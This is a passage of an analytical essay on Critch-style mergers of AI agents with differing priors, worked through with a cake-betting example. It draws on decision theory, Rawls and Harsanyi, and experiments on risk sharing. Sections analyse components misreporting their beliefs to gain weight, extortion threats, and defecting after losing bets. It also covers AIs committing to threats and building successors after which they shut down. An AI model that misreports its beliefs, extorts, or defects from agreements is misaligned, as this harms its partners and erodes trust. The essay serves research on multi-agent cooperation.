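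The same redescription works for every bet. We could say that two duellists each care more about the worlds in which they survive, which would make the duel a fair exchange. Gayer and colleagues describe a man who pays $100 for a worthless ring because he believes it will let him see the future. We could say that he just cares a great deal about worlds in which such rings work. If this redescription justifies the bet over the cake, it also justifies selling him the ring.

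The caring view also undermines the defence that the component that gains weight earned it by being accurate. If probabilities are a kind of taste, that component just cared more than its rival about the sort of world that turned up, and didn't predict anything better. Anyone who uses this defence therefore can't also say that the components had no factual disagreement.

The swap and the bet also differ in how they turn out. Once Alice has swapped her banana for an apple, she and Bob both have what they like. Once the cake looks red, Bob has nothing, and he is as hungry as he would have been in a green world. Gayer and colleagues make a related point: a utility function still describes what is good for someone after the uncertainty has gone, but by then a probability has been revised or become meaningless. A defender can answer that Bob's self in the green world is eating the whole cake,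 but then the bet sacrifices one self for another.

The view is most plausible for priors that nothing could correct. Two ideal reasoners might share all their evidence, follow every argument through and still differ about which kinds of universe to take most seriously. Their beliefs are then hard to distinguish from what they care about, and the bet between them does look like a trade. But most disputes that would matter in a merger involve beliefs that could be corrected. If two governments disagree about whether a treaty will hold or how fast the seas will rise, each can explain why it thinks the other is wrong, and each would want to know if it were wrong itself.

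## Would a component refuse to merge for fear of losing?

Each component agrees to merge expecting the other to lose the bet. Bob knows that he gets nothing if the cake looks red, but the 27 he expects already includes that risk and is still more than the 20 he would get from a split. The same is true of Alice.

Bob might object that going without cake would be far worse for him than a utility of 0 suggests. In that case, his utility for it should be lower, say −70. The bet is then worth 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 70 = 20 to him, the same as a split. The merged agent is also indifferent at this point. After seeing red, it has weights of 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so giving her the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 70 = 20, and splitting it also scores 20. If Bob dreaded the loss any more than this, the merged agent would split a red cake. Because the utilities already account for a component's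 fear of losing, it would need some other reason to refuse to merge.

### Terms worse than the outside option

The simplest reason for a component to refuse a merger is a low starting weight. Suppose Alice and Bob can each be sure of half a cake without the robot, and a proposed merger gives Alice 15% of the starting weight. The robot would then split a red cake and give Bob all of a green one. Alice expects 18 from this policy, which is less than her guaranteed half cake is worth to her, so she refuses even though the policy is Pareto optimal. The merger lacks what Critch calls "BATNA dominance", which requires that each component expect at least as much from the merger as from its outside option.

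Raising Alice's weight to 2/11 may not be enough. At that weight, this policy and the even bet tie, so the robot can choose between them at random, and the even bet needs at least a 2/9 chance for Alice to expect 20. Critch suggests altering the utility functions very slightly to avoid such ties. The edge of the attainable set then becomes curved, and the weights determine a single point on it.

Alice is objecting to her starting weight. The prospect that her weight will shift can make a merger easier to accept. If each of them could get something worth 22 alone, the bet would satisfy both, but no policy that ignored the colour could, because it would have to provide 44 in total and one cake yields at most 40.

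*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes two AIs that refuse to merge because the merged agent would be too cautious. They have found a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure that it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ. On its own, each AI would try its guess, because it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A merged agent that averaged their priors would give each guess a 45% chance, so it would value an attempt at 1.35, less than 2, and not try either guess. A merged agent that judged each AI's prospects by that AI's own beliefs could try both guesses, as the two AIs would have done separately.

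### Doubting one's own prior

Bob may doubt his view of the colour. Let c be the probability he gives to Alice's model being the right one. His probability of green is then 0.9 × (1 − c) + 0.1 × c, and the bet is worth 30 times that, or 27 − 24c. This is less than 20 when c is above 7/24, or about 29%. So Bob wants the bet only if he trusts his own model at least about 2.4 times as much as hers, which is a large difference given that he knows Alice has seen the same evidence. If he considered her an equally good judge, the bet would be worth 15 to him and he would take the split.

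If Bob has these doubts, he has a different prior, which the robot can take into account if he reports it. If each person gives the other's model a probability above 29% and their starting weights are equal, the robot splits the cake whatever it sees.

The case is harder if only Bob has doubts. Suppose he gives Alice's model 40%, so his probability of green is 58%, while she remains 90% sure of red. With equal starting weights, the robot still gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob. Bob values this policy at 17.4 and would refuse to merge if he could have half a cake elsewhere. The robot could instead toss a fair coin at the outset to choose between this policy and one that splits a red cake and gives Bob a green one. Alice would then expect 22.5 and Bob 21.6. The obstacle is again the proposed terms, and a modest change to them would make merging acceptable to Bob.

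### Judging by the worst case

Some components might judge each policy by its worst possible outcome, a rule decision theorists call maximin. Bob's worst outcome is no cake under the bet and half a cake under the split, so by this rule he would choose the split even if he were 99.99% sure of green.

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) argued that this rule is irrational. In his example, you live in New York and can take either a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, you should take the dull job however unlikely a crash is, and by the same logic you should never cross a street. Harsanyi argued that people who follow the rule act as if the worst outcome were almost certain. He thought the rule was sensible only where maximising expected utility would lead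 to much the same choice.

Maximin can sometimes favor merging. If two nations expect an arms race without a shared AI system, the worst result of staying apart may be a war, which could be worse than losing every bet inside the merger. A nation that reasons this way would join, but hold out for a policy without bets or for a guaranteed minimum.

The philosopher John Rawls, whom Harsanyi was criticising, agreed that maximin is usually a bad rule and defended it only for exceptional choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists his three conditions: there is little basis for estimating probabilities, the cautious option is good enough that further gains matter little, and the alternatives include outcomes one could not accept. Rawls later said that the first condition plays only a minor role. The bet over one cake clearly meets neither of the other two. A permanent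 merger that controlled most of what two nations depend on might meet both, even if each nation had firm opinions about the odds.

### Paperclips and staples

Dai also describes two AIs that would refuse an ordinary merger even though they agree on all the facts. One wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the other into staples. Each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both could fail by fighting a destructive war or by converting half the universe each.

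Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI merge into an agent that maximises the sum of their utilities, and that this agent would have a 98% chance of success with paperclips and a 97% chance with staples. It would make only paperclips. The staple AI would lose everything over a difference of one percentage point, so if it knew these numbers in advance, it would refuse to merge. Changing the fixed weights doesn't help. If staples count for slightly more, the agent makes only staples, and the paperclip AI refuses instead. At the one ratio of weights where the two plans tie, the agent has no reason to prefer a lottery over either plan, because a lottery's expected utility can't exceed that of the better plan.

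The AIs can repair the deal by agreeing on a coin that both trust, tossing it before the merged agent does anything else, and having the agent pursue whichever goal wins. With a fair coin, the paperclip AI has a 49% chance of success and the staple AI has 48.5%. What the AI with the worse chance should accept depends on how well it would do without merging, although Dai thought it should insist on something close to 50%. If a war would give the paperclip AI a 40% chance of success and the staple AI 30%, both would prefer the merger to war with any coin that favours paperclips between about 41% and 69% of the time.

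Dai concluded that two rational AIs might be willing to merge only into an agent that standard decision theory calls irrational. Critch's framework allows the coin flip, because his merged agent can choose between policies at random at the start. The weights must make the two plans' weighted sums equal, so that the agent can choose either plan.

The AIs could also bet on a disputed fact instead of flipping a coin, if they disagreed about some observation as strongly as Alice and Bob disagree about the cake. The paperclip AI would then expect a 0.9 × 98% = 88% chance of success and the staple AI about 87%, so both would prefer the bet to the coin. But these chances cannot both be right, whereas the AIs agree about the coin's odds, so the loser of a coin flip would have understood its chances.

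The coin toss also shows that fear of losing explains little by itself. An AI that accepts a fair toss accepts what it believes is at least a 50% chance of getting nothing, while Alice and Bob each believe their bet carries only a 10% chance of getting nothing.

### Suspicion of a willing partner

Somebody might have inside information about a cake, though not about a fair coin. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved that private information alone cannot lead rational people to bet. Their theorem concerns traders who have already made every trade their prior beliefs support, do not enjoy risk, and agree on how to interpret new information. If it is common knowledge that all of them would accept a further trade, none of them strictly gains from it. Their only remaining motive to trade is the hope of a favourable bet, so one side's willingness is bad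 news for the other. The economist Milton Harris named the result after Groucho Marx, who said he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

We can retell their worked example with the cake. This time Alice and Bob have the same prior over the colour and a clue numbered from 1 to 5.

| Clue | Chance of this clue and a red cake | Chance of this clue and a green cake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
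| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Alice can't tell clue 1 from clue 2, or clue 3 from clue 4. Bob can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Suppose the clue is 3. Alice knows only that it is 3 or 4, so she thinks red has a 2/3 chance. Bob knows only that it is 2 or 3, so he thinks green has a 2/3 chance. Both would like to bet a dollar at even odds.

Then each considers when the other would accept. After clue 1, Bob would know that red was 80% likely and would refuse. So if Alice had narrowed the clue down to 1 or 2, she could infer from his acceptance that it was 2, which makes green 75% likely, and she would refuse too. Likewise, Bob would refuse if he had narrowed it down to 4 or 5, because Alice would never accept after 5. Both therefore accept only after clue 3, when red and green are equally likely. The bet is then worth nothing to either, and anyone who dislikes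 risk even slightly will decline it.

The theorem doesn't rule out the original bet over the cake, which comes from different priors. Milgrom and Stokey allow priors to differ and assume that people have already traded on those differences. Here, the merger agreement is that earlier round of trading. But Alice may not know whether Bob is eager because of his prior or because of something he has seen.

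Suppose she thinks there is a probability s that he has already looked at the cake. If he hasn't, he accepts the bet anyway, and if he has, he accepts only if the cake is green. Given that he accepts, her probability of red is

0.9 × (1 − s) / (0.9 × (1 − s) + 0.1).

Alice needs this to be above 2/3, and it is until s reaches about 78%. If she had started only 70% sure of red, she would have refused to merge at a suspicion of about 14%. So merging can stay worthwhile despite a good deal of mistrust only when the disagreement is strong.

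### Misreporting beliefs

A component may also lie about what it believes. One reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues thought that rewarding accuracy would prevent this, but Critch considers the problem unsolved. Another reviewer doubted that components would be willing or able to state their beliefs precisely enough.

In the cake example, Bob can gain by understating his confidence. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice reports honestly, but Bob, who is 90% sure of green, says he is only 50% sure. If the cake looks green, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.1 and Bob's by 0.5, and Bob still gets the whole cake. If it looks red, the robot multiplies their weights by 0.9 and 0.5. Alice then has about 64% of the weight, but she needs 2/3 to get the whole cake, so the robot splits it. By his true beliefs, Bob now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, instead of the 27 he would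 expect if he reported honestly.

The reviewer's argument does hold for some lies. If Bob copied Alice's forecast to avoid losing weight, the robot would always split the cake and he would expect only 20. He would also gain nothing by claiming to be surer than he is. But he would gain by pretending to be less sure, because that insures him against red at Alice's expense.

Alice can feign doubt too. The table shows what each expects by their true beliefs, with Alice's figure first.

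| | Bob says 90% green | Bob says 50% green |
|---|---|---|
| Alice says 90% red | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice says 50% red | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. When both say 50%, the weights never move and the whole gain from the bet disappears.

Finer slices would reduce the incentive to lie but not remove it. Suppose the robot could divide the cake in any proportion and both had logarithmic utility, so that each got a share of the cake equal to their share of the weight. If Alice reported honestly, Bob's best report would be about 63%. In a merger with many components, his own weight would hardly affect the total, so with logarithmic utility honesty would be very nearly his best policy, as the reviewer expected.

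Critch points out that Alice might also exaggerate her outside option to get a higher starting weight. If Bob would have no cake without the robot, she could falsely claim that she can get 28 elsewhere and demand the policy worth 29 to her and 18 to him. If Bob could get 20 elsewhere, the same bluff would make him reject the deal.

Alice can reasonably refuse to merge if she suspects such tricks, even if she is confident about red. If she expects Bob to feign doubt and can't do the same, the merger is worth only 18 to her, which is less than half a cake.

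### Promises a loser could not keep

Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. Besides worst-case reasoning (maximin), he relied on what he called "the strains of commitment". The choice is permanent, so the parties must be able to keep to it even if they end up in the worst position. If they agree to terms they could not bear to honour, they are not acting in good faith. Waldron (2015), in *The Strains of Commitment*, emphasises that this argument doesn't depend on maximin. It concerns what someone can honestly promise, so it can apply even to a gamble with excellent odds.

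This is a practical problem for a merger as well as a moral one. Bob can probably bear to give up one cake, but suppose Alice knows that if it looks red, he will seize half of it whatever he has signed. His offer then amounts to half of a red cake and none of a green one. That is worth 18 to her, so she will refuse, even though she is the one who expects to win.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls requires the parties to choose principles they could willingly endorse, not just grudgingly comply with. This seems too strict for most contracts, since people repay plenty of debts without enthusiasm. It is more reasonable for an arrangement that nobody can leave and that shapes everything else they do. The requirement therefore suits a permanent merger between nations, which is close to a constitution, better than a merger over one cake, which is like a debt.

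Harsanyi rejected Rawls's claim that cautious principles are easier to justify to the people who must live under them. If the original choice had really taken place, he argued, everyone except the worst-off could complain about an ancestor who had given the worst-off too much priority. Bob would have a similar complaint against himself if he refused the bet and the cake then looked green, because he would have half a cake instead of a whole one in the case he had thought 90% likely.

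This is a good answer to someone who thinks the bet is too risky, but it doesn't make Bob's promise any more reliable. Harsanyi also thought that Rawls's ideal society relied too heavily on its members' sense of justice, and that whole societies have sustained such public spirit only for short periods, as in revolutions or very popular wars. If he was right, Alice should be wary of a bet that only an unusually public-spirited loser would honour.

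Moehler (2018) argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about morality more than about decision theory. Rawls left probabilities out to protect the separateness of persons, while Harsanyi gave everyone an equal chance of every position to model an impersonal point of view. Components about to merge know who they are and have their own probabilities, so neither model describes them well. The requirement of good faith still applies, because it depends only on what the components could do if they lost.

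### What refusal costs

A component that refuses to merge still has to coexist with the other one. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* shows how separate AI agents with different priors can end up in conflict. Suppose one agent demands resources from another and threatens to do something terrible if it doesn't get them, but the target is unsure whether the threatener has really committed itself to this. If the target would lose 20 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out, it should give in only if it thinks the chance of a real commitment is above 20%. If the threatener believes that the target puts this chance at 50%, it will commit itself and expect the target to give in. But if the target actually puts it at 10%, it will refuse, and the threatener will carry out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. If they had agreed on the chance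 and known that they agreed, the threatener would have foreseen the refusal and made no threat.

One solution the post proposes is to build a single joint agent. Otherwise, the parties could design their separate agents together, or at least agree on a way to form shared probabilities in dangerous encounters. The post suggests choosing the probabilities that best fit data both sides have seen. Averaging the probabilities the agents report would not be enough, because the target of a threat would gain by understating how seriously it took the threat.

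So a component that dislikes the bet has options besides conflict. Bob could refuse to bet and still offer to merge with fixed weights and half the cake each. However, Alice might turn this down, because components judge their outside options by their own beliefs too. Suppose the two would otherwise fight over the cake, each is 80% sure of winning, and fighting reduces each one's payoff by 3. Each expects 0.8 × 30 − 3 = 21 from a fight, which is more than a guaranteed half. Both would reject the fixed-weight merger and fight, leaving the winner with 27 and the loser with −3. Both would have preferred the bet on the cake's colour, which would have left its loser with 0.

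## Would a losing component renegotiate or defect?

Once the cake looks red, Bob will want a different policy. But under bet-like weight shifting, any change that helps him at that point makes Alice worse off, so she has no reason to agree unless Bob can make refusing even worse for her.

### Why no new deal suits both

After a history h, the merged agent chooses the rest of its policy to maximise

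W₁ × E₁[U₁ | h] + W₂ × E₂[U₂ | h].

Here W₁ and W₂ are again the current weights, and each component has updated its beliefs on h. Suppose both weights are positive. If another continuation were better for Bob and no worse for Alice, it would raise one term of the sum without lowering the other, so the agent would already have chosen it. The rest of the policy is therefore still Pareto optimal by the components' updated beliefs.

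For example, suppose the robot will find a second cake after the first red one, and Alice and Bob still hold their original opinions about colour. Alice's weight is now 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1. If the second cake looks red too, Alice gets all of it. If it looks green, the weights become equal again and the robot splits it. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 from this cake, and Bob expects 0.9 × 20 = 18. Bob might propose repeating the original bet, so that he gets the whole of a green cake. This would raise his expectation to 27 but lower Alice's to 27. He would gladly compensate her with red cake, which he thinks is unlikely to appear, but she already gets all of any red cake.

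It also doesn't help Bob to point out that he would have had the whole first cake if it had looked green. The first cake matters now only because its colour changed the weights. Critch notes that the best action after a given history doesn't depend on what the agent would have done after a different one. He adds that this is also why it is a mistake to let sunk costs affect a decision.

A merger with fixed weights is easier to reopen than one whose weights shift with beliefs, because Alice and Bob would both rather bet on the colour of each new cake as long as they disagree about it. Once the weights have shifted, the loser has reason to complain but nothing to offer the winner in exchange for better terms.

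### When both would reopen the deal

The argument needs both weights to be positive. At a weight of zero, the agent ignores a component even when helping it would not hurt the other. If Alice has no use for the icing, a robot that gives Bob no weight may scrape it into the bin. Bob can ask for it, and Alice has no reason to object.

Stability also requires the components to have considered what happened possible. Critch and Russell point out that an optimal policy can do anything after an observation that the components gave zero probability. Suppose the cake looks blue, which neither Alice nor Bob thought possible. The formula multiplies both weights by zero, so every action scores zero, and a robot that throws the cake away still counts as Pareto optimal. Both would want to renegotiate, but they would have no weights to start from.

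Alice and Bob could guard against this by giving every colour some small probability. But if Alice gave blue one chance in a million and Bob gave it one in a thousand, a blue cake would multiply the odds in Bob's favour by 1,000. Who got the cake would then depend on figures that neither of them had thought about for more than a moment. Real agreements cover far more situations than their makers can list, so this problem would come up often.

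The last exception is a change of belief that does not come from the robot's observations. Suppose that before the robot sees the first cake, Bob thinks again and decides that Alice is right about red. Both are then 90% sure of red. As we saw earlier, a lottery between giving Alice the whole cake and splitting it is then better for both than the bet, so both would want to change the policy. The same would happen if Bob had learned something that the robot's sensors could not detect. A policy that takes the components' later evidence into account would cover the case where Bob learns something, but it is hard to write a rule in advance for what someone will conclude by thinking again.

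Even here, renegotiation only raises Bob's expectation from 3 to 4, and it has to happen before the robot looks at the cake. Once the robot has seen that the cake is red, Bob still has nothing to offer.

### What a threat does to the bet

Bob may be able to threaten Alice, however. Suppose he can spoil the cake before she eats it. When the cake looks red, he tells her that he will spoil it unless he gets half. He was going to get nothing, so spoiling it leaves him no worse off. If Alice believes him, she gives him half, because half the cake is worth 20 to her and a spoiled cake is worth 0.

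Alice can do the same if the cake looks green. The loser then gets half in either case, so the result is the same as if the robot had split the cake from the start. Each of them expected 27 from the bet, but once they both foresee the threats, each expects only 20.

The outcome is no better if only Bob can spoil the cake. As in the earlier case where he would seize half of a red cake, Alice will refuse the bet if she could be sure of half a cake without the robot, and will accept the merger only if it always splits the cake. Bob's power to make the threat therefore leaves him 7 worse off by his own estimate, and he would gladly give it up before the robot looks at the cake.

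Alice doesn't have to be certain that Bob means what he says. If she refuses and he spoils the cake with probability q, she expects 30 × (1 − q), which is less than the 20 she gets from splitting when q is above 1/3. Suppose a robot gives Alice a weight of 0.9 and Bob 0.1, and treats Bob's sabotage as one more fact about the world. It scores a refusal at 27 × (1 − q) and a split at 20, so it splits when q is above about 26%. It gives in at a lower probability than Alice because it also puts some value on Bob's half.

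If the chance of sabotage is fixed, Alice and Bob would have wanted this at the outset, since a bet that ends in a spoiled cake more than 26% of the time is worth less to them than a split. But the chance may depend on how the robot responds. If Bob can read its policy and see that it gives in to threats, he has an incentive to make one. Critch lists this as an open problem and warns that without a better account of how a machine should decide when others can copy or simulate it, the components might give it a policy that invites extortion.

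### What makes a threat believable

Once Alice has refused, Bob gains nothing by spoiling the cake. If doing so takes even a little effort, he would rather walk away, and if Alice knows this, she can ignore him.

Bob's threat to spoil the cake is believable if he has already arranged for it to happen automatically, or if he expects to deal with Alice again and wants her to take him seriously. A threat is also believable if he would rather carry it out than back down. Suppose that leaving the merger would get Bob 5 and disrupt the robot so badly that Alice got only 10. Under the policy he gets nothing from a red cake, so he would leave, and Alice would do better to offer him half. A loser's threat to leave is therefore often easier to believe than a threat to destroy something.

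Arranging to carry out a threat automatically is dangerous when both sides can do it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AIs, gives the example of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If each needs time to check what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before discovering that they can't both have 60%. Each could promise to back down if the demands clashed, but that promise would give the other a reason to demand more.

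### Can they make conflict cheaper?

The group's research agenda is about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave every agent at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. The agents make the same demands and give in as often as before, but a failure to agree does less damage. For example, two AIs that would have gone to war could agree to simulate the war and accept the result. Or an AI could adopt an extra goal that it doesn't otherwise care about, and respond to threats against that goal as it would to threats against its real ones. An enemy could then threaten the extra goal instead, and if it carried out the threat, little of value would be lost.

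The agenda describes a version by DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) that leaves nobody worse off than if they had given in completely. In the cake example, Alice gets 20 if she gives in to Bob's threat, and Bob gets 0 if he drops it. So when she refuses, he could spoil half the cake and leave her the rest, instead of spoiling all of it.

Spoiling half the cake when Alice refuses is wasteful, but it means she does no better by refusing than by giving in. If she kept the whole cake whenever she refused, she would always refuse, and Bob would not agree to an arrangement that made his threats worthless.

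The table compares the possible results if either person can threaten after losing. In the third and fourth rows, the winner refuses half the time.

| What happens after the robot looks | Winner gets | Loser gets | Each expects beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loser accepts the result | 30 | 0 | 27 |
| The winner gives in | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The winner refuses half the time, and the loser then spoils the cake | 10 | 10 | 10 |
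| The same, but the loser spoils only half | 20 | 10 | 19 |

Spoiling half the cake instead of all of it nearly doubles what each of them expects. But it doesn't restore the 27, because the loser still makes the threat and often gets half the cake for it. Safe Pareto improvements reduce the damage from a broken bargain, but by design they leave bargaining power unchanged, so they don't give a loser any reason to honour the original bet.

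Even the smaller benefit isn't guaranteed. In the fourth row, Alice gets 20 whether she refuses or gives in, so she might start to refuse every time, and Bob's average after a loss would fall from 10 to 0. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Bob should take part only if Alice refuses no more often than she would have if he had stayed out, so he needs a way to check what she would have done. They might also insist on different ways to soften the conflict and fight over those.

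An early commitment can rule out such an arrangement, and the group plans to test whether current language models recommend commitments of that kind. In its experience, these models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background.

### When a loser would rather leave

A component can also defect without threatening anyone, by taking back its resources and going its own way. The temptation is strong for a component that has just lost a coin toss. In Dai's example of the paperclip and staple AIs, both initially prefer a fair toss to a war. But if the staple AI loses, it gets nothing from keeping its word and would do better to fight, if it still has the means. The paperclip AI can foresee this. Unless something holds the loser to the result, the loser will start the war that the toss was meant to prevent.

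A procedure that each side does best to follow would avoid the problem. If Alice cuts the cake and Bob chooses a piece, neither has a reason to cheat. But each ends up with half, so this kind of stability again leaves them with 20 instead of 27.

Unlike the loser of a toss, the loser of a bet still expects to win any later bets. Suppose the robot finds a series of cakes, and Alice and Bob never change their opinions. After any cake, Bob can leave for good and take half of every later cake. He has to choose between leaving now and staying to the end. The table shows how many more cakes he needs to expect before he would rather stay.

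| Red cakes minus green cakes so far | Odds against Bob | Bob stays if the robot will find at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 more cake |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 2 more cakes |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | 7 more cakes |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | 10 more cakes |

Bob knows that at odds of 81 to 1, he will get nothing from the next cake even if it looks green. He stays because he expects that a run of green cakes will restore his weight and that he will then get nearly every cake. If he could put off deciding whether to leave, he would have even more reason to wait.

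Bob's patience depends on still trusting a model whose predictions have been wrong. If he adopts Alice's view after the first red cake, he expects only 0.1 × 20 = 2 from the second, and he would leave at once no matter how many cakes were to follow. The sceptic in the earlier coin example is in a similar position, because once it has learned to forecast as its rival does, it has little chance of regaining its weight. A component that learns from its mistakes may therefore be more likely to leave than one that doesn't.

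### The frozen lake

Desai and colleagues examined how a losing component would see its prospects as a merged agent acted. They used FrozenLake, a simple simulated grid where an agent moves north, south, east or west, and added a second goal. Component 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would go as intended. Component 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ice was slippery, so that each move had a 20% chance of carrying the agent to a neighbouring square it had not aimed for.

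They first ran the agent on ice that was not slippery. It headed for goal 2, in the top right corner. Each successful move multiplied component 1's weight by 1 and component 2's by 0.8, so eight in a row shifted the odds in component 1's favour by a factor of about 6. At frame 9, after the eighth success, the agent turned downwards and headed for goal 1.

An agent with the same policy then started on slippery ice and slipped on its first move. Component 1 had assigned this probability zero, so its weight fell to zero, and the agent went to goal 2.

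Desai and colleagues estimated what the losing component expected at each point by running 100 simulations from every step of both journeys. In each simulation, they assumed that the loser was right about the ice and measured the reward the agent went on to collect for it. On the slippery ice, component 1's expectations collapsed as soon as its weight reached zero. On the other ice, component 2 still thought the agent would probably reach goal 2 until frame 9, when its expectations fell sharply.

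Component 2 noticed so late because nothing it saw had surprised it much. It gave each move an 80% chance of success, which meant about a 67% chance of at least one slip in any five moves. It therefore expected a slip, and a single slip would reduce its rival's weight to zero. Meanwhile, the agent was still heading the right way, and the lost weight had not yet changed any action that component 2 cared about.

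So a losing component may seem content for a long time and then suddenly want to leave. By then it may be too late to undo what the agent has done, and the other component will have had little warning. Component 1 collapsed quickly for a different reason. It had ruled out slipping altogether. If it had given each slip a 1% chance, the first slip would have shifted the odds against it by a factor of 20, and it might still have had some hope.

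The experiment shows when a losing component would have a motive to defect, but not whether it would act on that motive, because Desai and colleagues only calculated expectations. Neither component could leave, make a threat or propose new terms. The two journeys also took place in one small world, where each component wanted one of two goals and no compromise was possible.

### What people do when they can leave

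Economists have tested something similar with people who agree to share their winnings. The winner, who has to hand over money, is the one tempted to break the agreement. Bob is in the same position, since keeping the agreement now means giving something up for somebody else.

*Risk Pooling, Commitment, and Information* (Barr, 2003) describes an experiment with 678 people in 23 Zimbabwean villages. On the first day, participants chose one of six gambles, each with an even chance of a high or a low payment, and played it. On the second day they played again, but in 20 villages they could first form groups that would share all winnings equally. In eight of these villages, nobody could leave a group. In six, members could leave in secret after learning the result of their own gamble. In the other six, members could also leave, but only by raising a hand in front of the whole meeting.

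| Rule about leaving | Joined a group | Winners who left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can leave | 69% | – |
| Members can leave in secret | 41% (64 of 157) | 7 of 32 |
| Members can leave in public | 36% (66 of 183) | 1 of 34 |

Nobody who had received the low payment left a group. Most of the winners also stayed, even when they could have left unseen. Part of the reason is that villagers could avoid forming groups with people they didn't trust. They also knew one another and would go on living together. In four of the five villages where Barr could check, the groups resembled the networks in which people already helped each other.

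Only eight winners broke their word after the gamble, but far fewer people joined a group beforehand when members were free to leave. Groups had at most five members when leaving was public, compared with up to 12 when nobody could leave. This suggests that the fear of defection may prevent more merger agreements than defection ends.

Public exit did not encourage more people to join, which is odd because almost nobody used it. Barr suggests that some people stayed out because they feared being tempted and then shamed, and others because they wanted to avoid a quarrel with anyone who left. Barr and Genicot (2008), in *Risk Sharing, Commitment, and Information*, likewise find that people share less risk when nothing outside the group binds them, and that they can share more when they know less about who has defected. They explain this partly by the cost of punishing a defector. Making defection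 visible therefore discourages it, but may also discourage people from making the agreement.

Two AIs or two governments might not care about their reputations the way villagers do. Charness and Genicot (2008), in *Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-horizon Experiment*, removed most of these social ties by pairing participants anonymously in a UCLA laboratory and not letting them talk. In each round, one randomly chosen member of the pair received 200 units on top of a fixed income. Both then saw who had received the money and decided how much to give the other. Participants could not formally leave the pair, but they were free to give nothing. After each round, the pair had either an 80% or a 90% chance of continuing together, depending on the session. The experimenters paid participants for a single round, drawn at random at the end, so that nobody could rely on good and bad rounds averaging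 out.

Lucky participants gave an average of 23.7 units when the chance of continuing was 80% and 49.5 when it was 90%. They gave nothing in about 35% and 24% of cases respectively. When both participants had the same fixed income, a gift of 100 would have made them equal, but the average gifts were 28.2 and 55.5. So people only partly kept to an unspoken agreement, but they gave about twice as much when they expected nine more rounds as when they expected four. Their gifts shrank over the rounds in the 80% sessions and held steady in the 90% sessions. More risk-averse people gave more, as one would expect if they were giving in order to get help later.

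This matches the cake example, in which Bob stays as long as enough cakes remain. But the participants had a better reason to be patient than Bob does, because a fair draw decided each round, and anyone who gave in one round was as likely as not to need help in the next. In a merger, a component that has lost several times may have the worse model, and the more clearly it recognizes this, the less it can expect in return for staying.

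Participants gave less when one partner had a fixed income of 20 and the other 120, although the theory behind the experiment predicted that they would give more. Charness and Genicot suggest that unequal partners may find it harder to agree on an amount, or may not see themselves as part of the same group. Weight shifting makes components steadily less equal as bets are settled, so if they behave like these participants, their cooperation could weaken over time.

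## Can components be bound to a bet they may lose?

A loser can break a bargain only if it still exists, wants something the bargain denies it, and has some means of getting it. If the cake turns out to be red, Bob loses the bet, but he is still hungry and can still reach the table. A merger that removed either his hunger or his ability to reach the table could survive his loss, whatever he thought of the bet.

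### Where the components go

Critch's players stay outside the machine they share. For example, two nations that commission a joint AI system keep their armies, and a couple can unplug their robot. The threats and exits discussed so far all arise in this kind of merger.

Components can also survive as parts of one agent, like departments in a company. Each part may control a vote, a piece of information or a step in every plan, which it can withhold after losing a bet. The AI researcher Richard Ngo compares such a merger to a marriage. A couple could act with perfect consistency if one spouse made every decision and took the other's wishes into account. Ngo thinks most people would refuse this arrangement, because a spouse with complete power would have no reason to keep considering the other's wishes. Couples and democracies therefore divide power and accept some inconsistency. This is wasteful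 by Critch's standard, but it allows the parts to trust the merged agent.

In a third kind of merger, the components build a new agent, give it everything they have and shut down. None of them is left to defect afterwards, so they can cheat only before the handover.

Dai mentions an alternative for minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves. Each adopts the same combined utility function, so both keep their powers but neither has a reason to defect. Someone, perhaps a trusted third party, has to check that both made the change. Dai noticed that if a whole society formed groups this way, the last two groups would have no third party left to check them.

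Critch's nations can't fully use either method. Their AI systems could shut down in favour of a successor, but their governments and citizens would remain, with most of their old interests and some of their powers.

### Building a successor together

Tim Freeman proposed a way for one AI to prove to another what code it runs. An AI can easily show someone a program, but it is harder to show that it follows that program. In Freeman's scheme, the AI agrees to be replaced by a new machine. Both AIs monitor its construction and check that it runs the promised code. The old AI then gives the new machine all its resources and shuts down.

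Dai extended this to mergers and called it secure joint construction. It has four steps:

1. The two AIs exchange proposals until they agree on a decision procedure.
2. They build a machine to run it, and each monitors the whole process.
3. Each transfers all its resources to the machine.
4. Both shut down.

The obvious moment to cheat is the third step, when Alice has handed over her resources and Bob still has his. Dai proposes writing this case into the machine's code. If only one party transfers its resources, the machine acts exactly as that party would have acted, and it carries out the joint plan only if both transfer. If Bob keeps his resources, he therefore faces the same rival he would have faced without a merger.

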